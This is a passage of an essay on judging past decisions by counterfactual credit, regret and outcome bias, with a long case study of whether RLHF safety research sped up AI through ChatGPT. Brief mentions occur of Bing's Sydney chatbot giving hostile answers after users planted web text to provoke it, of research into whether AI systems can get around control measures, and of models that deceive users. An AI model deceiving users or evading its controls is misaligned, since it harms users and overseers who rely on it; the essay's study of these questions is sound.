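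So the difference a single choice makes is the right guide for making it, as long as the person choosing correctly predicts what everyone else will do. The three funders went wrong because they treated each other's payments as settled when nobody had paid yet. Shapley values are better suited to dividing credit for a result that has already happened, for instance to split a prize.

Even then, dividing credit this way takes more guesswork than the exact fractions suggest. The assessor has to estimate what every possible group of actors would have achieved without the rest, and ten actors can form 1,023 groups. The shares also depend on how the actors are listed. If one of the three researchers who reported the flaw had been two organisations that each reported it, the two together would get half the credit instead of a third. An assessor should settle the list before calculating anything,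 then repeat the calculation with another reasonable list to see how much the shares change.

### Gathering evidence of influence

None of this arithmetic can begin until the assessor knows who contributed at all. Political scientists often use process tracing, in which they look inside a single case for the traces that a proposed cause would have left. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts the evidence into four tests. They differ in how likely a true claim is to pass and how likely a false one is, which an assessor can express as a likelihood ratio. With some illustrative numbers:

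| Test | Passes if claim is true | Passes if claim is false | Likelihood ratio after a pass | Likelihood ratio after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 48 | 0.05 |

A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing proves little. If a campaigner says that a pamphlet changed a minister's mind, the minister must at least have had access to it before deciding. An assessor who thought the claim as likely as not should lower that estimate to about 11% if the pamphlet came out too late. A smoking gun is evidence that strongly supports a claim if found. A note in the minister's handwriting saying "the pamphlet convinced me" would raise the estimate from 50% to about 94%, but its absence hardly matters because most ministers leave no such note. A straw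 in the wind shifts the odds slightly in either direction. Doubly decisive evidence would settle the matter whether the claim passed or failed, but it is rare in real cases.

Process tracing can establish that a cause operated without showing that the result depended on it. For example, records might prove that a minister relied on one report, even though another report would have led to the same decision.

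Contribution analysis is a looser method for programmes that have no comparison group. John Mayne, who worked for Canada's Auditor General, described it in *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (2001). The evaluator writes out the steps from the programme to the result, collects evidence for each step and for rival explanations, and drafts an account of what the programme contributed. They then gather more evidence on the weakest parts of that account and revise it. The method supports a modest claim, that the programme plausibly contributed, and the evaluator has to discuss everyone else who was pushing for the same thing. It would suit an assessment of the claim that one research group was behind the AI companies' safety frameworks.

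Advocacy is especially hard to evaluate, as Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt explain in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011). A campaign can work well for years and lose, then win because of an election it did nothing to bring about. Opponents also adapt, so a tactic that succeeded once may fail the next time. Teles and Schmitt advise funders to evaluate advocates over the long run instead of single campaigns, partly by asking well-informed people which groups have influence and adjust well to changing conditions. This is sensible advice for choosing whom to fund, but it is less useful for grading an old plan. A reputation for influence often comes from having been on the winning side, so relying on it reintroduces outcome bias.

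### Did safety research speed up AI through ChatGPT?

The most heated argument of this kind concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce answers the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and others developed the method for language models at OpenAI as a step towards safer AI. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks it helped start a race. *What just happened?* (Ngo, August 2026) traces how work done in the name of safety advanced AI at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

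According to Ngo, Dario Amodei justified building larger language models at OpenAI partly by arguing that safety researchers needed models capable enough to learn from human feedback. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. A series of papers on RLHF led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better. Meanwhile, John Schulman, who had co-written an early paper on AI safety, worked on WebGPT, which could search the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, because a model that can look things up might be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT then reused much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

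This is good evidence that safety-motivated work went into ChatGPT. Some of it is memory and hearsay from years later, but the shared code and staff are nearly conclusive. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) also describes how part of his own team moved on to putting RLHF into products. The dispute is about how much difference that work made.

Christiano wrote his defence in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. He argued that researchers could hardly study RLHF's failures, or build more ambitious methods on top of it, before someone got the basic version working. As for the harm, he thought RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line". Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, he said. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but by then other people would be doing it anyway.

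Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, answered that RLHF was almost the only thing separating ChatGPT from GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF. He also denied that the result was overdetermined, writing that in the year and a half since GPT-3, the only other company to set up RLHF was Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. (The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.) Christiano thought it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with its users and had made it easy for many people to try, when they had not noticed how good language models had become.

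In judging how much credit RLHF deserves for the product, Ngo relies on OpenAI's report that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. He says the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning, which would make this a direct test of Christiano's view. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared InstructGPT, which had had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, with ordinary GPT-3, which had had neither. When the paper compared the two methods on models of equal size, people still preferred RLHF, but by a smaller margin. The raters were also similar to the people whose preferences InstructGPT had learned to satisfy. Ngo conceded in the comments that accounting for this similarity could greatly reduce RLHF's advantage.

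A closer comparison is between two models that OpenAI sold in 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the second had RLHF in the usual sense. Christiano had seen head-to-head results that suggested a real but modest improvement, though he was comparing the models on similar tasks, not on popularity with the public. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of RLHF. And the older model already used human feedback, because it had learned by copying answers that people had rated highly. The claim that ChatGPT would have succeeded "without RLHF" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether that means without reinforcement learning or without the ratings.

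The last piece of evidence is Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, notorious for its hostile and erratic answers. Both Ngo and Habryka take it as an example of what happens without RLHF. In 2023, though, Habryka was relying on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Christiano replied that Microsoft had just trained it badly, since Sydney kept repeating itself in a way that text-davinci-002 did not. Sydney could also search the web, where users were planting text to provoke it. It is weak evidence at best. Overall, the evidence suggests that RLHF made ChatGPT better and less embarrassing to release, which matters a good deal to a large company, but it doesn't show that a free chatbot without RLHF would have failed.

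### From billions of dollars to weeks

The separate effects of many causes can add up to more than the total variation in an outcome. Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable because, if ChatGPT, GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI and every other influence each got credit on that scale, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment. But another commenter gave the example of two founders who would each have given up without the other, so that each made the whole difference to their company. Christiano himself later pointed out that for independent causes, the variances add up. If a hundred such causes each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the total variance is 100 × 10² = 100², so the standard deviation is $100 billion, although the separate effects add up to $1 trillion.

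The gap narrowed further when Habryka explained that he was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion a year. Christiano was happy to accept an increase of 2–5% on that basis, and the two men then translated it into time. Their estimates, along with two others from the wider argument, are:

| What the estimate removes from history | How much later powerful AI would arrive | Whose estimate |
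|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models | A few days | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | Habryka |
| The AI safety community's work at the companies | At most 2–4 years | A commenter on Ngo's post |

The two estimates for ChatGPT conflict. Habryka's is higher mainly because he thinks the money ChatGPT attracted went more directly into the race for very powerful AI. The first and last rows look even further apart, but both can be true because removing one researcher changes much less than removing a whole community. People who disagree about whether "safety research" sped up AI often have different rows in mind.

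### When everyone says that someone else would have done it

Christiano said that Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good without him, since Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if Christiano had told him that RLHF would remove a commercial obstacle. Christiano doubted this, because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

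Ngo extends Habryka's point to the whole industry. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, who had led the first RLHF work on language models at OpenAI, pushed for large language models and then led development of a chatbot called Sparrow. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and were building Claude. So the other companies that might have launched a chatbot first also had safety-minded researchers building their systems, and those researchers could justify their work by saying that someone else would do it.

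Each of them could have been right even if the group made a large difference. Suppose five companies could each launch a successful chatbot, three of them because of safety-minded teams. Each company would take three years on average by itself, and is as likely to launch at any moment as at any other. The first launch then comes after an average of 3/5 of a year, or 7.2 months. Without one of the safety-minded teams, the average wait is 3/4 of a year, or 9 months, so that team can truthfully say it brought the launch forward by less than two months. Without any of the three, the average wait is 18 months. Together they brought the launch forward by 10.8 months, twice the sum of their separate effects.

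The right number to use depends on whether the teams' decisions were linked. If each team had decided independently, it could have changed only its own 1.8 months. But these researchers read the same essays, moved between the same companies and accepted the same argument. Somebody who had refuted that argument in 2019 might have changed all three decisions. For grading a plan that many people followed, the better comparison is therefore with a world in which none of them followed it.

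That comparison still needs a real "someone else", meaning a team that did not depend on safety researchers or on their reasons. Some evidence suggests there was no such team. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said he expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, and Ngo recalls that few people there took language models seriously as a route to human-level AI. But by early 2022 Google also had a conversational model called LaMDA, which Christiano says it had trained without RLHF and which Ngo's history leaves out. Given LaMDA, good chatbots would probably have arrived soon anyway. It is less clear when the rush of investment would have begun, because Google had not given the public free access to a chatbot.

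The date the assessor chooses has to apply to the benefits as well as the harm. If someone else would have developed RLHF a year later, Christiano's team sped up the commercial race by at most a year and gave safety researchers at most one extra year to study the method. One of Ngo's commenters called it "accounting fraud" to treat only the good effects as things that would not have happened otherwise. Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating only the harm that way. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, told Ngo that he would have made the same choices as Christiano and would change course if they had made things worse, but he wanted the benefits counted. He argued that today's models mostly refrain from the damage they could do and that people can read much of their reasoning as ordinary text. Ngo attributed most of the good news to luck. Companies also had commercial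 reasons to make their models behave, so some of those benefits would probably have happened anyway.

Similar reasoning lay behind arguments about an "overhang", a stock of unused potential that makes later progress more sudden. Christiano argued that if researchers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and change would be more abrupt once they caught on. Ngo objects that safety researchers used such arguments to justify speeding up one ingredient of AI after another, always assuming that some other ingredient would stay scarce. If everyone does this, no ingredient stays scarce. A commenter replied that the argument was about the pace of progress rather than the date, since an early start with fewer chips could still slow progress through the most dangerous stage, when extra months matter most. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it assumes that the early start doesn't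 attract money for more chips, and ChatGPT attracted a great deal.

Ngo doesn't claim to know whether faster AI has been bad for the world. He says he is confident that people reasoned badly, and that they chose among hard-to-check counterfactuals to suit themselves. The history supports this less firmly than it supports the claim that their work fed into ChatGPT. When a commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, hardly a friend of the AI companies, had praised a 2020 paper by Christiano's team, Ngo said it moved him a little towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet. He also withdrew a charge that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on how models improve with size, after learning that OpenAI had delayed it for about six months. (Whether safety researchers had the power to do anything better is a separate argument, which *Did the alignment community underestimate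 its power* takes up.)

Restraint is even harder to credit than action. Any one company can launch a product, but preventing a launch requires every company to hold back, so a company that holds back alone achieves little. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. Anthropic gave up a head start and gained very little, because OpenAI launched anyway and the race continued. If every company had held back, each could have claimed credit for the whole difference, while the Shapley value would have given them equal shares.

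Credit is also hard to assign when small groups have ideas they never publish. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, told Ngo that early in 2023 the group had discussed ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts. It published nothing about these ideas, and he thinks the group would have become richer and better known if it had pursued them. Another commenter suggested that researchers publish a cryptographic hash of such an idea and reveal the text years later. This would show who had the idea and when, but not whether they could have made it work, which, as someone else pointed out, is usually most of the job.

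## Comparing the plan with the alternatives available then

An assessor who has worked out how much a plan contributed still needs to compare it with the alternatives available at the time. The best available plan may have achieved little, and funding a plan that did some good may have taken money from a better one.

### A good choice that looks foolish

Suppose a funder can afford one of two proposals. A is a long research programme that pays off only if AI progress is slow enough for it to finish. B prepares emergency measures, which are of some use at any speed but matter more if progress is fast. The table shows how many percentage points each would take off the risk of a catastrophe. (The numbers are illustrative, and A has nothing to do with the Plan A of *AI 2040*.)

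| | Slow progress | Fast progress | Average, at a 60% chance of slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The funder thinks slow progress is 60% likely and chooses A. Progress turns out to be fast, so A achieves nothing, while B would have achieved five points. A was still a much better choice than B if 60% was a reasonable estimate, even though it looks like a mistake in hindsight.

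A would also have been the better choice at a much lower estimate of the chance of slow progress. If that chance is p, A is worth 10p and B is worth 3p + 5(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 5/12, or about 42%. So a critic who accepts the numbers in the table and calls A a mistake has to argue that the chance of slow progress was below 42% given the evidence at the time, not just that progress turned out to be fast.

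The critic can also dispute the payoffs. If A would have reduced the risk by only 6 points even with slow progress, the break-even probability rises to 62.5% and the funder should have chosen B. Settling that dispute takes evidence about how A reduces risk, rather than about how likely slow progress was.

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, compared mechanistic interpretability with black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it. She thought evaluations could provide up to 85% of what the field needed. Others hoped interpretability could provide all of it after some breakthroughs, but she doubted there was time for those breakthroughs. So whether someone was right to fund interpretability in 2023 depends heavily on how much time they could reasonably expect to have.

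Planners could make this easier to judge. In *What just happened?*, Ngo suggests that people publish the beliefs their decisions depend on, and later either admit that those beliefs were wrong or say that their reasons have changed. A break-even probability would be useful to publish. Suppose the funder had written "we back A as long as slow progress is at least 42% likely", and a year later put the chance at 30% but kept funding A with no new reason. That would be a mistake even if progress then turned out to be slow.

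### Regret

When planners have no good basis for a probability, they can compare plans by regret, the gap between what a plan achieves and what the best available plan would have achieved in the same circumstances. If progress is slow, plan A has a regret of 0 and plan B has a regret of 7. If progress is fast, plan A has a regret of 5 and plan B has a regret of 0.

The minimax regret rule, usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, selects the plan whose worst regret is smallest. Here that is A, whose worst regret is 5, compared with 7 for B. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it can select the plan with the lower average result. At a 30% chance of slow progress, A averages 3 and B averages 4.4, but the rule still selects A. A planner who wanted the best guaranteed result would choose B at any probability, because it always achieves at least 3.

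Retrospectives tend to count regret only in the world that occurred. If progress turned out to be fast, they would mention the 5 points that A's backers missed but omit the 7 points that B's backers had been ready to risk.

Minimax regret is also awkward because an option nobody chooses can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a third proposal, C, is a crash programme that scores 0 points if progress is slow and 12 if it is fast.

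| | Slow progress | Fast progress | Worst regret without C | Worst regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 12 | – | 10 |

Adding C to the list changes the rule's result from A to B. Yet B no longer has the highest average at any probability of slow progress, because A's average is higher whenever slow progress is more than 42% likely and C's is higher whenever it is less than 70% likely. If half the money buys half the effect, splitting the budget between A and C gives 5 or 6 points, which is better than B at either speed.

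Averages are less fragile, but they also depend on which options are listed. Without C, A is the best single choice if the funder thinks slow progress is at least 42% likely. Adding C raises that threshold to 55%. An assessor who adds an option that nobody had at the time can therefore make a sound decision look like a mistake.

### Which alternatives belong on the list

The plan should be compared with alternatives that someone had proposed by the time of the decision and that had backers with the means to carry them out. The policy that looks ideal in hindsight usually fails this test. A critic who wishes that AI companies had signed a binding safety agreement in 2020 should be able to say who was proposing one, which companies might have signed, and who would have enforced it.

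Old interviews are a good source of the alternatives considered at the time, because the interviewees did not know what would happen. The experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* were most excited about interpretability, black-box evaluations and governance research. Ryan Greenblatt wanted to check whether AI systems could get around the measures meant to control them. Another interviewee wanted to know how an international watchdog could detect that someone was training a large model. Three thought it was bad to campaign for a pause in AI development, and one was in favour.

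The interviews omit some proposals, including views like those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), because nobody from MIRI was available. An assessor would have to add, for example, the six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 that the Future of Life Institute proposed in an open letter in March 2023, and the indefinite worldwide halt that Eliezer Yudkowsky called for in *Time* that month.

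Both proposals had well-known backers, but the backers had no power to stop anyone. A funder in 2023 could have paid for a campaign for a pause, but could not have guaranteed that one would happen. So the campaign belongs on the list of alternatives, and its value is the good a pause would do multiplied by how much the campaign would raise the chance of getting one. Proposing the same thing later is another alternative. Ngo quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's view that a willingness to pause would achieve much more later, and that an early voluntary pause might use up that willingness.

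The date also matters for judging research. Nine of the 17 experts thought that the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, and some criticised MIRI's abstract research in particular. Evan Hubinger defended it by saying that when MIRI did much of this work, there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, and empirical research had looked "way less good three, four years ago". This is the right kind of defence because it compares MIRI's theory with the experiments possible at the time.

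The argument that there was little to experiment on is stronger for some years than for others. It was true in 2014. By 2020, GPT-3 existed and researchers at OpenAI had moved from teaching simple behaviours in toy environments to training language models on human feedback, so someone who chose pure theory that year had experimental work as a real alternative.

Comparing a plan only with the options available at the time can also be too lenient, because the planners helped determine which options were available. Three of the experts said the field had long underestimated public outreach and policy. One blamed a general mistrust of governments. Another, Holly Elmore, suspected that people wanted the technical work they enjoyed to be the best way to save the world. If so, the planners had few political proposals to choose from partly because they had not looked for any. An assessor should separately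 list the options a reasonable search would have found, and judge the planners' search as its own decision.

### Doing nothing, and the burden of proof

Doing nothing is a tempting baseline because it is always available, but anyone who uses it in a real case has to say what would have happened without the plan. Its score of zero in the table is an assumption made for the example.

Whether Anthropic's existence looks beneficial depends on the alternative it is compared with. A commenter on the opening post of Ngo's series expected many readers to think it good that the company exists, since it has done more alignment research than whichever leading AI company would otherwise have taken its place. This assumes that the alternative was a less careful company of similar strength. If the alternative was one fewer competitor, Anthropic also has to make up for adding to the race. Ngo replied that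 the case for the company relied too heavily on its belief in its own good intentions, and that scientific breakthroughs in alignment would have reassured him more. Breakthroughs would be easier to verify than intentions, but judging their value would still require asking whether other people would have made them.

A plan can also do harm and still have been the right choice. Suppose A speeds up AI and so adds 4 points to the risk if progress is fast. At a 60% chance of slow progress, A is worth 4.4, still more than B's 3.8. A is better than doing nothing if the chance of slow progress is above 29%, but better than B only if it is above 56%. Between those two figures, A's supporters can truthfully say it was better than doing nothing, even though its critics are right to call it a mistake because B was better.

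The burden of proof depends on the claim. Someone who says a plan did harm has to show that things would have gone better without it. A critic who calls the plan a bad choice has to name a feasible option that looked better at the time, though that option may be doing nothing. Before the decision, however, planners who want to take a risk on behalf of people who have no say in it should bear the burden of proof. They shouldn't be able to go ahead just because nobody else has a plan.

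### Was there a better route?

Commenters on Ngo's retrospective disputed the burden of proof. Ngo holds that safety-minded researchers set out to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities and did the opposite. One commenter argued that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI systems were weak. The commenter added that telling people how important AI would be was bound to make some of them race to build it, either because they doubted the danger or because they hoped to win and use their influence for safety. If that is right, there may have been no feasible way to reach a much better balance between the two, and it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake.

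Another commenter asked what the balance would have been if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. Ngo answered that he was using the history mainly as evidence that something was wrong with how the field's leaders made strategic choices. He uses "pessimization" to mean producing the opposite of one's stated goals, even if the result isn't the worst possible. In *What just happened?* he says that people who tend to do this can't be trusted with great power, and neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable.

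Judging the planners instead of the plan still requires a baseline. A surgeon whose patients mostly die may be incompetent, or may be the only one who accepts hopeless cases. Comparing the surgeon's results with those of other surgeons treating similar patients would help show which is true. Likewise, if capabilities would have pulled ahead of alignment under any plan, that outcome is weak evidence about the people who tried to prevent it.

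The commenter's explanation excuses writers whose warnings inspired somebody else to start an AI company. It is a much weaker excuse for researchers who built larger models themselves, because they could have declined. Declining might have changed little and would not have advanced alignment, but it would have kept them from working against their own stated goal, so Ngo's charge is most convincing when applied to them.

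Ngo also complains that people can excuse anything by imagining a bad enough alternative. The complaint is about the overhang argument, which holds that speeding up AI early makes later progress less sudden. Ngo considers this argument unfalsifiable in a sense, since "we can always construct counterfactuals which are worse than our current situation". This is fair, but critics are equally free to imagine a better world. One commenter thought it would have been better if chatbots had come later, because researchers would have had more years for deep thinking. But researchers might have spent those years on theories that fitted the eventual technology badly.

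Both sides' claims would be easier to check if they predicted what we should see by now. Christiano came close when he wrote that more investment in language-model agents would "significantly slow down progress later". Ngo points to the surge in AI investment that followed, which made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Christiano could answer that the surge would have been even faster without the early work. If he had initially predicted a specific pace of progress, people could now check whether the slowdown happened.

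### Plans that fail with little harm

Another exchange concerned an alternative that funders did have, which was to give MIRI more money. Ngo criticised Open Philanthropy, then the field's main funder, for giving MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and OpenAI $30 million the following year. Wei Dai, a longtime critic of MIRI's strategy, replied that MIRI had for years planned to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. A bigger grant to MIRI would have paid for that attempt.

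Wei Dai is right that an alternative should be judged by how its backers would have carried it out. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Wei Dai cited the plan as MIRI had stated it around 2013, the lack of a clear retraction, and what someone who had worked there told him. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited AI that would perform one decisive act. This is reasonable evidence of MIRI's ambition, but it doesn't show how MIRI would have spent the money.

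Ngo's better answer was that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully". The plan's first step was to work out a theory of how intelligent agents reason. MIRI did not succeed, but it used little computing power and built nothing dangerous in the attempt.

When a plan is unlikely to succeed, it matters a lot whether failure would do harm. Suppose two plans each have a 20% chance of reducing the risk by 10 points. If the first fails, the risk stays the same, so on average the plan reduces risk by 2 points. If the second fails, the risk rises by 5 points, so on average the plan increases risk by 2 points. The second plan would need a success rate above one in three to be better than nothing, while the first needs only some chance of success. The first plan's backers can therefore badly overestimate its odds without increasing the risk, although they may still waste money and talent.

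MIRI's plan did little harm when it failed because it failed early. If the theory had worked, the next step might have been for a small group to build an extremely powerful AI, and a mistake then could have been catastrophic. Ngo replies that the group would have understood the situation far better with a solved theory. That may be true, but the argument relies on the group using good judgement later. An assessor should ask how much harm failure would do at each stage, including those the plan never reached.

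The comparison should also include MIRI's activities other than research. According to Ngo, Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm Founders Fund later put money into the company. So MIRI's research may have done little harm while its networking helped a leading AI developer get started. Precautions also have drawbacks. MIRI kept its research private by default to avoid helping AI developers, but Cotra thought such secrecy cut researchers off from useful criticism.

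### How well can people judge what would have happened?

All these comparisons rely on claims about events that never happened. One example is the claim that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI the $30 million it gave OpenAI, people would understand alignment much better today. Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six standards for such claims in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996).

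- The claim should be specific about what changes and what follows. "Understand much better" needs an example, such as a theory that predicts when a model will deceive its users.
- The steps should be compatible with each other and with the change. A funder so impressed by MIRI would probably have made other grants differently as well.
- The change should rewrite as little history as possible. One foundation making a different decision is a small change, while the whole machine-learning profession coming to admire MIRI is a large one.
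- The steps should fit well-established theory, for instance about whether a small research group can absorb so much money at once.
- They should also fit known statistics, such as how often large grants to small theoretical groups lead to breakthroughs.
- The reasoning should have consequences that people can check in the real world. Open Philanthropy's funding for MIRI rose to $3.75 million in 2017. If money was what held MIRI back, its results should have improved in the following years.

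A claim can meet all six standards and still be false. The standards are better at exposing weak claims than at identifying true ones. The sixth is the most useful because it leads to new evidence.

Vivid detail can make an alternative seem more likely than it was. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts about other ways the Cuban missile crisis could have ended. The experts judged these endings more probable after breaking them down into specific scenarios, and their estimates could add up to more than 100%. Imagining other outcomes helps counter hindsight bias, but it can also make those outcomes seem too likely. An assessor should estimate the total probability of all the alternatives first, then divide it among them.

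In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde tested how accurately the standard statistical methods of the day could estimate what people in a job-training programme would have earned without it. The programme had assigned applicants at random, so the earnings of those who missed out gave him the right answer to check against. Without using that group, he estimated the same thing from survey data. Many of the estimates were far off, and some indicated that the programme had lowered earnings when it had raised them. Economists had much better data for this than anyone has about AI strategy.

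IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, took another approach in its FOCUS programme, which used simulated worlds, including the strategy game *Civilization V*. Participants studied a simulated history and estimated what would have happened if some detail had been different. The organisers could then change that detail, rerun the simulation and score the estimates against the result, as they would score forecasts. But a game has fixed rules that players can learn, so a high score would be only modest evidence that someone can judge how AI would have developed without ChatGPT.

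A verdict on a plan often doesn't need a precise answer. Suppose the assessor in the first example can say only that B would have achieved between 2 and 8 points with fast progress. The break-even probability for A then lies between 22% and 53%. The funder's estimate of 60% is above this range, so A was the better choice whichever figure is right. If the evidence had supported only a 45% chance of slow progress, the choice would depend on how well B would have done, and the assessor should leave the verdict open.

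## How much a good or bad outcome shows

The funder who chose proposal A on a reasonable 60% estimate made the right choice, even though A achieved nothing. Many people would still think less of the funder because of the result, which is outcome bias. Outcome bias can occur without hindsight bias, because an assessor can correctly judge how likely success was at the time and still mark down a decision that ended badly.

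### Experiments on outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated the effect of knowing the outcome by telling people the odds. They asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

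Each student rated both versions, which were placed well apart in the list. Across seven pairs of cases, students rated the successful version 0.70 higher on average. Many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, but those seven had also shown the bias.

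In a further experiment, 40 people used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate choices about money gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man's choice to give up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300 scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The ratings also depended on what the rejected option would have paid. When the man kept the $200, his choice scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. An AI plan can likewise look wise merely because a rival plan failed.

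In the last experiment, the bias led people to prefer the worse decision-maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for them both. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was ordinary, and the other had an unknown mixture of red and black. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was a mistake if the first card was red, since that suggested the unknown deck held more red cards, but it was sensible if the card was black. When the classmate had won both times, despite switching by mistake, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. When the classmate had lost both times, despite switching sensibly, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

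Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case in a preregistered online study of 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The decision scored 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was d = 1.10 when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. The original study found gaps of 0.53 and 0.21, but its different design makes the results hard to compare. Aiyer and colleagues tested only one scenario and had no group that didn't know the outcome, so they couldn't tell whether success raises people's ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

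Only 44 people in the new study, about 6%, said that the outcome should not count, and they showed the bias too (d = 0.64). Most of the others apparently saw nothing wrong with judging a decision by its result. If a retrospective describes a failed plan as a good choice, such readers will see that as an excuse.

### Coaches after a one-point loss

Unlike the people in these experiments, professional coaches have something to lose by judging badly. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, the economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price looked for the same bias in American basketball by comparing what coaches did after narrow wins and after narrow losses. A one-point result is almost no evidence about a team's strategy. As Price explains in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, teams that win by a point and teams that lose by a point have nearly identical records in the five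 games before and the five games after.

Coaches reacted to the result even when the game was close. Price reports that in more than 20,000 games, they were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. BYU News' *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again* reports a larger difference: coaches made changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. The two accounts may define a close game differently. The economists estimate from their model that the hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

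Coaches also reacted to luck. A coach has almost no control over how well opponents shoot their free throws, and betting markets can't predict it. Yet when opponents made 80% of these shots instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is small, but the coach had no good reason to react.

An earlier version of the work, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), found the same habit among professional football coaches. *Replication* (2023), in the *Journal of Economic Psychology*, confirmed the basketball result and also found the bias in the top women's league, college basketball and the National Football League. The bias had weakened over time in some cases, so professionals may be able to unlearn it.

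If an AI bill passes by one vote, its backers ran much the same campaign as they would have if it had failed by one vote. An assessor who gives planners little credit for a narrow failure should give them just as little for a narrow success.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can help in judging a decision. Their experiments could show bias because they told participants everything the decision-maker had known. Real assessors rarely know that much, which is one of Hedden's reasons for treating an outcome as a clue to what evidence was available at the time. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

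Forecasters often defend a failed prediction by saying that it was still reasonable. Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, accepts that this may be true but says the failure is itself some evidence that the prediction was not reasonable. Considering the outcome is fair even if the forecasters could not have known it, because it serves only as evidence about the quality of their reasoning, which was already good or bad before anything happened.

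In 1992 the psychologists Hershey and Baron criticised other research on judging by outcomes for not showing that this was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. The ordinary fallacy is to argue that a decision must have been bad because bad decisions lead to bad outcomes and this outcome was bad. But a bad outcome does make it more likely that the decision was bad, as long as bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do.

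Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Call a plan sound if it was a good choice on the evidence of the time. Then:

odds that the plan was sound, after the outcome = odds before × P(outcome if sound) / P(outcome if unsound)

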